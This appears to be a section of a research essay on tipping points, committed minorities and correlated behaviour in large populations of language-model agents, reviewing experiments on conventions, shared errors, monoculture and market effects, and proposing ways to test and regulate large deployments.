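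Noise can also eliminate tipping points. Iijima and Oyama study games with two actions, each of which becomes more attractive as others choose it. They show that sufficiently patient newcomers have only one equilibrium when the noise is small and the population is large enough for that level of noise. In that equilibrium, they all choose the action that would pay more on average if every population share were equally likely. In the stag hunt from earlier sections, stag pays 4p and hare pays 1 + p, so the averages are 2 and 1.5. Patient newcomers would therefore all hunt stag wherever the population starts, while naive learners would settle on hare if less than one third of the population hunted stag at the start.

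The guarantee covers a limited period, and a longer period requires a much larger population. If each newcomer sees one random agent's choice, each additional average lifetime multiplies the population size in the proof by more than 400, though the true requirement may be far smaller. More importantly, the theorem concerns one agent's effect, so it leaves open what a committed 10 per cent could do. It also doesn't cover agents who learn by trial and error or revise their choices.

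### Experiments with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether committed minorities could change a group's convention, using 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired the members at random and showed each pair a face to name. Partners earned money if they entered the same name and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know how large the group was. After a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on another.

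The researchers ran five pairs of groups, each with one group whose minority was below 25 per cent and one whose minority was at or above it. All the smaller minorities failed, the largest of them at 21 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants in their groups were using the new name at the end. All the larger minorities succeeded, and those of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the others. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

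Ten small groups don't provide enough data to locate a threshold precisely, but the result agrees with a model in which people choose the best response to their last 12 interactions. The model predicts a threshold of about 24.3 per cent in large populations, and this threshold hardly changes between 20 and 100,000 agents. Extending the result to large populations depends on the model, since no group in the experiment had more than 30 members. Centola and colleagues also warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value. Their participants had no attachment to the old name, whereas people often have emotional reasons to keep real conventions.

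The groups mixed at random, so hubs can't explain the result. Different patterns of contact might well change the threshold. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), earlier work found that the threshold depends on how agents meet in groups.

### Experiments with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. The agents saw their last few interactions in the prompt, and they gained 100 points for matching their partner's word and lost 50 for failing to. They adapted to this history, but their underlying models didn't change. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used a mean-field model based on the responses of other language models to estimate thresholds for large populations.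 The table gives some of the extremes.

| Population | Agents | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, weaker word established | 48 | 2% |
| Llama-2-70b, stronger word established | 24 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, weaker word established | 24 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, easier direction for one pair | Mean-field limit | 3% |
| The same pair in reverse | Mean-field limit | Over 63% |

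Two per cent of 48 agents is a single agent. The range is wide because the models favour some words over others, even when the rewards are equal. After two failed interactions, Llama-3.1-70B chose one word 85 per cent of the time, but when the two words were swapped in that history, it chose the other word 45 per cent of the time. Such asymmetries make agreement on one word stable and agreement on the other easy to upset. A small committed group may therefore succeed mostly because the population was already inclined to change. In the third row of the table, the population abandoned its convention without any committed agents.

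These populations also show how large N must be for the infinite limit to be reliable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted each model's probability of choosing a word after every possible history, then simulated populations of many sizes with no committed agents. Small groups could settle on either word. Once populations were large enough, those that reached agreement always chose the same one. Two agents were enough for one combination of model and word pair, while another needed about 10,000.

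Thresholds for committed minorities depend on population size in a similar way. *Indirect tipping* reports that as the population grows, the threshold can rise or fall, depending on the model and the words, before it settles at a constant share. A test with 24 agents may therefore overestimate or underestimate how secure a convention would be among a million.

All these committed agents followed a fixed rule, so the experiments don't show that a selfish learner would choose to do the same. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' game, a committed agent in a minority of 25 per cent initially averages about −12.5 points per interaction, whereas an agent that conforms averages about 62.5, because only the committed agents fail to match it. If the two words are equally good, the committed agent gains nothing from changing the convention. A learning-aware agent would have reason to accept the lower score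 only if it preferred the new convention and expected enough others to join.

### Telling the cases apart

When a minority moves a population, researchers can distinguish the explanations by varying the minority's size, the population's size and how long the minority stays committed.

| Case | Slightly more committed agents | Same number in twice the population | After they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
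| Weak coupling | Slightly larger shift | About half the shift | Quick return |
| Coupling just below 1 | Noticeably larger shift | About half the shift, if it was small | Slow return |
| Tipping point | Little change, or complete change at the threshold | May fail entirely | New convention remains |
| Committed hub | Little change, unless they are also hubs | Same shift, if the hub keeps its share of attention | Return at a speed set by the coupling |

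The most informative test for a tipping point is to end the commitment partway through the change and see whether the change continues. In Flint and colleagues' simulations with three available words, the committed agents could often stop before the change was complete, and the population finished it without them. When they stopped too early, the third word sometimes took over.

Coupling is easier to measure in advance, because stronger coupling slows recovery from a small disturbance. Average effort returns two thirds of the way to equilibrium in about 17 updates at a coupling of 0.4 and about 1,000 at 0.99. A slow recovery therefore suggests that small pushes may have large effects. An experimenter could test whether influence depends on precise observation, as in Iijima and Oyama's public-goods example, by adding noise to what agents see and checking whether the influence disappears.

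Seeing no effect is poor evidence that a population is safe from a minority. Centola told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that little happens at 24 per cent and that a group has no way of knowing it is just short of the threshold. Even above the threshold, change can be slow at first. In the example with three observations and 12 per cent committed, 28 per cent of the others use the new word after 20 rounds, and 98 per cent use it after 30.

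## Whether many AI agents are many independent players

In a mean-field model, individual variation averages out because the agents vary independently. The limits on pivotal players and on norms in large populations depend on similar assumptions. These assumptions may not hold for AI agents, because many of them can run on the same weights, follow the same prompt, use the same tools and change overnight with the same update. A deployment of a million agents may therefore contain far fewer independent players, and their number has to be measured.

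### The effective number of agents

Suppose that N agents each take an action with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' actions. The average action combines N variances with N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so its variance is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

The average of N_eff independent agents would have variance σ²/N_eff. The two variances are equal when

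N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which is the effective number of agents. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ and then hardly changes. A million agents with ρ = 0.05 average out like 20, and so would a billion. If each of a million drivers is equally likely to take either of two routes, the share on one route has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points when the drivers are independent and 11 points when ρ is 0.05. In a population this large, even a correlation of one in a million halves the effective number.

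Published effective numbers are not always comparable. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) notes that another common version, computed from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, has ρ² where this formula has ρ. By that version, the million agents with ρ = 0.05 would count as 400.

The effective number describes how much the average fluctuates, not how much influence an agent has. An agent that changes only its own action still moves the average by 1/N, even if N_eff is 20. The effective number also doesn't determine how a population behaves. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point about majority votes, using a model in which all agents copy one common choice with probability ρ and otherwise choose independently. With ρ = 0.05 and two equally likely routes, the population splits almost evenly in 95 per cent of rounds, and all agents take the same route in the rest. In another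 population with the same ρ, the agents might instead share a probability of choosing the first route that varies a little from round to round, following a beta distribution centred on one half.

Both populations have an effective number of 20. In the copying population, more than 90 per cent of agents take a given route in one round out of 40, compared with about one in 150,000 in the drifting population. If 1,000 such agents vote, the probability that one further agent is decisive is 0.024 in the copying population and 0.003 in the drifting one, compared with 0.025 if the voters are independent. Correlation among the others therefore doesn't increase a single agent's influence in either case, and may remove most of it.

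### Correlation without coordination

Correlated behaviour makes the mean field random, as a common shock does, but it doesn't turn the agents into a bloc. One way to tell correlated agents from a bloc is to change their share of the population. In the effort game, a bloc works harder as its share grows, whereas identical naive learners make no effort at any share.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used another method to separate baseline similarity from deliberate matching. They asked 16 language models and a group of people to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner, and some were rewarded for differing from one. When any valid answer was enough, two copies of the same model agreed more often than two people did, and this held for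 all 16 models. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time and people 3.5 per cent.

The models therefore adjust their similarity to incentives, but they converge much more easily than they stay different. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the results. These models did not communicate. Agents that can exchange messages may coordinate more extensively. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents in one evaluation had joined a common action.

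### Shared errors

Most researchers who measure correlation between models look at mistakes, because accurate models agree on right answers even if they have nothing else in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected if errors were random. Among 71 models on another, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

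Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms.

Copies of one model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions that play on common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It also simulated a prediction market in which copies of one model bet on the answers in turn after seeing the current price. Raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 left the effective number of independent agents between 1.41 and 1.48. The market was right 66 to 70 per cent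 of the time, no better than a single agent.

Two other studies used mixtures of models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's orders that its response to mispricing didn't explain. The last column of the table gives 1/ρ, the highest the effective number could reach however many similar agents there were.

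| Agents | Task | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Misconception questions | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Different model families | Misconception questions | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Five models | Classifying software | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Seven models | Trading, apart from the response to mispricing | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The trading figure follows from Ross and colleagues' estimate that the variance of the average can't fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model.

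These correlations may overstate what the models share. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models look correlated if they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. Models that answer independently would then have an error correlation of 0.64, nearly as high as Begin and colleagues found among copies. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

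This correction can also remove too much. If all the models in a sample make the same mistake because of shared training, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues examined OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared as they added other developers' models. They conclude that the leaderboard data fit either explanation. A related problem arises when one model judges the same items repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that two models seemed far more consistent in their errors than others, until the researchers analysed correct and incorrect items separately.

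The right baseline for ρ depends on who is using it. Drivers all brake at a red light, so their braking is highly correlated but easy to predict. An agent forecasting the crowd needs the correlation that remains after accounting for everything it can observe. An engineer deciding how large to build a power station needs the total correlation, because the station must meet predictable peaks as well as surprising ones.

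### Similar answers and similar purchases

Agents often choose among several reasonable options, in which case there is no error to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

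Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but it is hard to say how much without human answers to the same requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes this comparison for 23 models and 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. These scores measure resemblance between texts, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula, but they are consistent with the error studies' finding that switching models adds more variety than asking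 one model again.

Shopping experiments show more directly how agents' similar choices could affect a whole market. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products in each of several categories. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 per cent of the time. Some stapler brands were never chosen. If shoppers in a market bought through these models, and half of them switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4, the watch's share would rise by about 10 percentage points even if no shopper's tastes changed.

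An update can have the same effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash went from preview to official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model began to favour the top row of the page instead of the bottom one. A seller can also exploit a shared bias. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite product descriptions, the average product gained 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share, depending on the shopping model. One rewritten description reaches every copy of a model, so a small seller can influence a large population, whereas in mean-field theory each member's influence is negligible.

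### What makes agents differ

*Cognitive Cells* (2026) predicts from the formula that anything that lowers ρ should raise the number of agents at which gains level off, by a calculable amount. Begin and colleagues tried several interventions. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70 to 62 per cent. Giving each of ten agents a role, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number from 1.6 to 2.1. Mixing two model families did slightly better, with ρ at 0.40.

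They traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model favour the kinds of answers evaluators preferred. In one model family, this stage raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. Developers use such training to make models more helpful, so they are unlikely to give it up for variety.

Slightly rewording a prompt does little to make answers more varied. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), asking for "any" computer scientist instead of "a" computer scientist produced 32.7 different names on average instead of 33.2. Personas work better. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), Moon, Cho and colleagues increased the diversity of answers on a creativity test by 79 per cent with a set of personas that an algorithm had evolved for that purpose. Personas may not need to be optimised in this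 way. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), descriptions of ordinary people produced more varied ideas than descriptions of famous creative people, and in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), having personas at all mattered more than which ones the agents had.

In practice, the main source of variety among agents may be their users. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, asked 348 people to choose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, then had agents choose for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose far more popular items than people did, while one with a 20-line summary of the person's past conversations chose slightly less popular ones. In an earlier comparison, with 1,000 Facebook users, personalised agents still leaned towards popular pages, but less than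 half as strongly as generic ones. The personalised agents also narrowed each person's range of topics. Different users' data can therefore make agents differ from one another while making each agent more predictable. That would make the averages in a mean-field model more reliable, though popularity is only indirect evidence about ρ.

Communication often undoes this variety. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of up to 30 copies answer questions and then revise their answers twice. On difficult arithmetic problems, the effective number ended at about 1.8 when agents saw each other's answers and about 6 when they reviewed only their own. Only teams that mixed model families got past the ceiling on the effective number. The study calculates this number from the variety of answers, so agents that independently reach the same correct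 answer count as duplicates. This makes the comparison between the two conditions more informative than either number alone.

The formula also shows how much a concentrated market matters. Let s_k be the share of agents that use model k, and H the sum of the squared shares. In a large population, the average correlation is

ρ = H·ρ_same + (1 − H)·ρ_cross

With Begin and colleagues' figures of 0.68 and 0.40, the effective number is at most 1.5 if everybody uses one model, 2.1 with four equally popular models, and 2.5 however many models there are. If different models were uncorrelated, the maximum with four would be 5.9. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes the current market as concentrated and the leading models as having overlapping training data and similar architectures. On these figures, that overlap reduces variety more than the small number of models does, so a market with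 many competing developers could still have few independent agents.

### Populations that interact

Correlations between separate answers don't show what happens when agents respond to each other. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped twice, and each trader saw the price and an estimate of that value. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely. A single average, how hard a model traded against a given mispricing, explained how closely the price followed, and the models that traded hardest left the smallest errors. This is encouraging for a mean-field description, although it comes from only three models.

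The result reversed when every agent received eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. At full participation, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. All the agents made the same mistakes, so adding more agents only reinforced the error. The agents affected each other only through the price, and the set-up did not require them to learn how the others learned.

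In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents had a more direct reason to anticipate each other. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They saw recent demand and earned a point for requesting when there was enough, or for not requesting when there wasn't. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that each make a request with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overload the resource about 26 per cent of the time with three agents and one unit, and 31 per cent with four agents and two units.

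That comparison is too harsh, because such restraint isn't in an agent's own interest. With these payoffs, independent selfish agents in a symmetric equilibrium would overload the resource 50 per cent of the time in the smaller game and 57 per cent in the larger. The smaller models did about as well. Only the larger models' results suggest harmful synchrony, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they didn't fully control the comparison between model sizes.

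Similar models don't always herd, either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which financial professionals received private information and could see earlier participants' decisions. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. So agents with the same training may start out more alike than people but copy each other less.

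Much larger populations exist, but they give researchers less control. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. Sign-ups are a poor count of independent players, since *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions continuing doubts about which accounts are really agents and how much humans are involved.

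*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of their communities and enforced them on others. This is the best evidence so far that agents adapt to one another in a very large population, though agents with the same training and similar instructions might also converge without influencing one another. A tenth of the posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), so the average post is a poor guide to what the population rewarded.

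Some researchers build the mean field into the simulation. In *MF-LLM* (2025), one language model writes a summary of what the population has done. Simulated individuals read the summary along with their own details and act, and the model then updates the summary. The individuals respond to the population as a whole and not to anyone in particular, as in a mean-field game. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) objects that such simulators take the participants at each step as given. A good match with real discussions therefore shows that a summary helps predict what participants say, but doesn't show that it predicts how many people will join in.

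### Testing and governing large deployments

Tests with a handful of agents can reveal a strong correlation. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their curve to teams of two to five and predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12 per cent. But such tests can't rule out a weak correlation. With ρ = 0.001, the average of 30 agents varies about as much as the average of 29 independent ones, while the average of a million varies about as much as that of 1,000 independent ones. A platform with a large population can detect correlations this small by checking whether the daily average varies more than it would if the agents were independent. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets monitor the effective number and consider disclosing which models their traders use.

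Developers should also test with false information that reaches every agent, since the same agents that steadied Ross and colleagues' market later destabilised it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents act more alike under stress. Simulated markets such as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where agents for buyers and sellers search, negotiate and trade, would be suitable for such an experiment.

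Releasing updates gradually would limit common shocks. Suppose one developer's agents make half of all purchases in a market, and an update moves 20 per cent of their choices to a different product. Releasing it to all the agents at once shifts that product's share by 10 percentage points, while releasing it to 1 per cent of them shifts the share by 0.1 points and leaves the rest as a comparison group. However, such a small trial could miss a tipping point.

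For regulators, the number of agents matters less than who can change their behaviour. A company that runs 100,000 agents for its own profit is one large player, and rules on market power or liability can apply to it directly. If 100,000 unconnected people use the same model, none of them is a large player, but their agents can still fail together. Staggered updates, independent sources of information and a mixture of models address that risk. A general rule against similarity would go too far, because similar agents are useful when everyone gains from making the same choice. They also improved prices in Ross and colleagues' market as long as their information was sound.

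Regulators would need to know how many agents each operator runs in the same market, what share of decisions (not accounts) depends on each model, and how correlated agents' actual decisions are after accounting for public information. Laboratory studies can't supply these figures. The most useful experiment would change the policy of a known share of agents and track how everyone else's behaviour changes over the following weeks, compared with a similar market that the change didn't reach. This would directly measure a bloc's influence over other learners, which correlations alone can't do.
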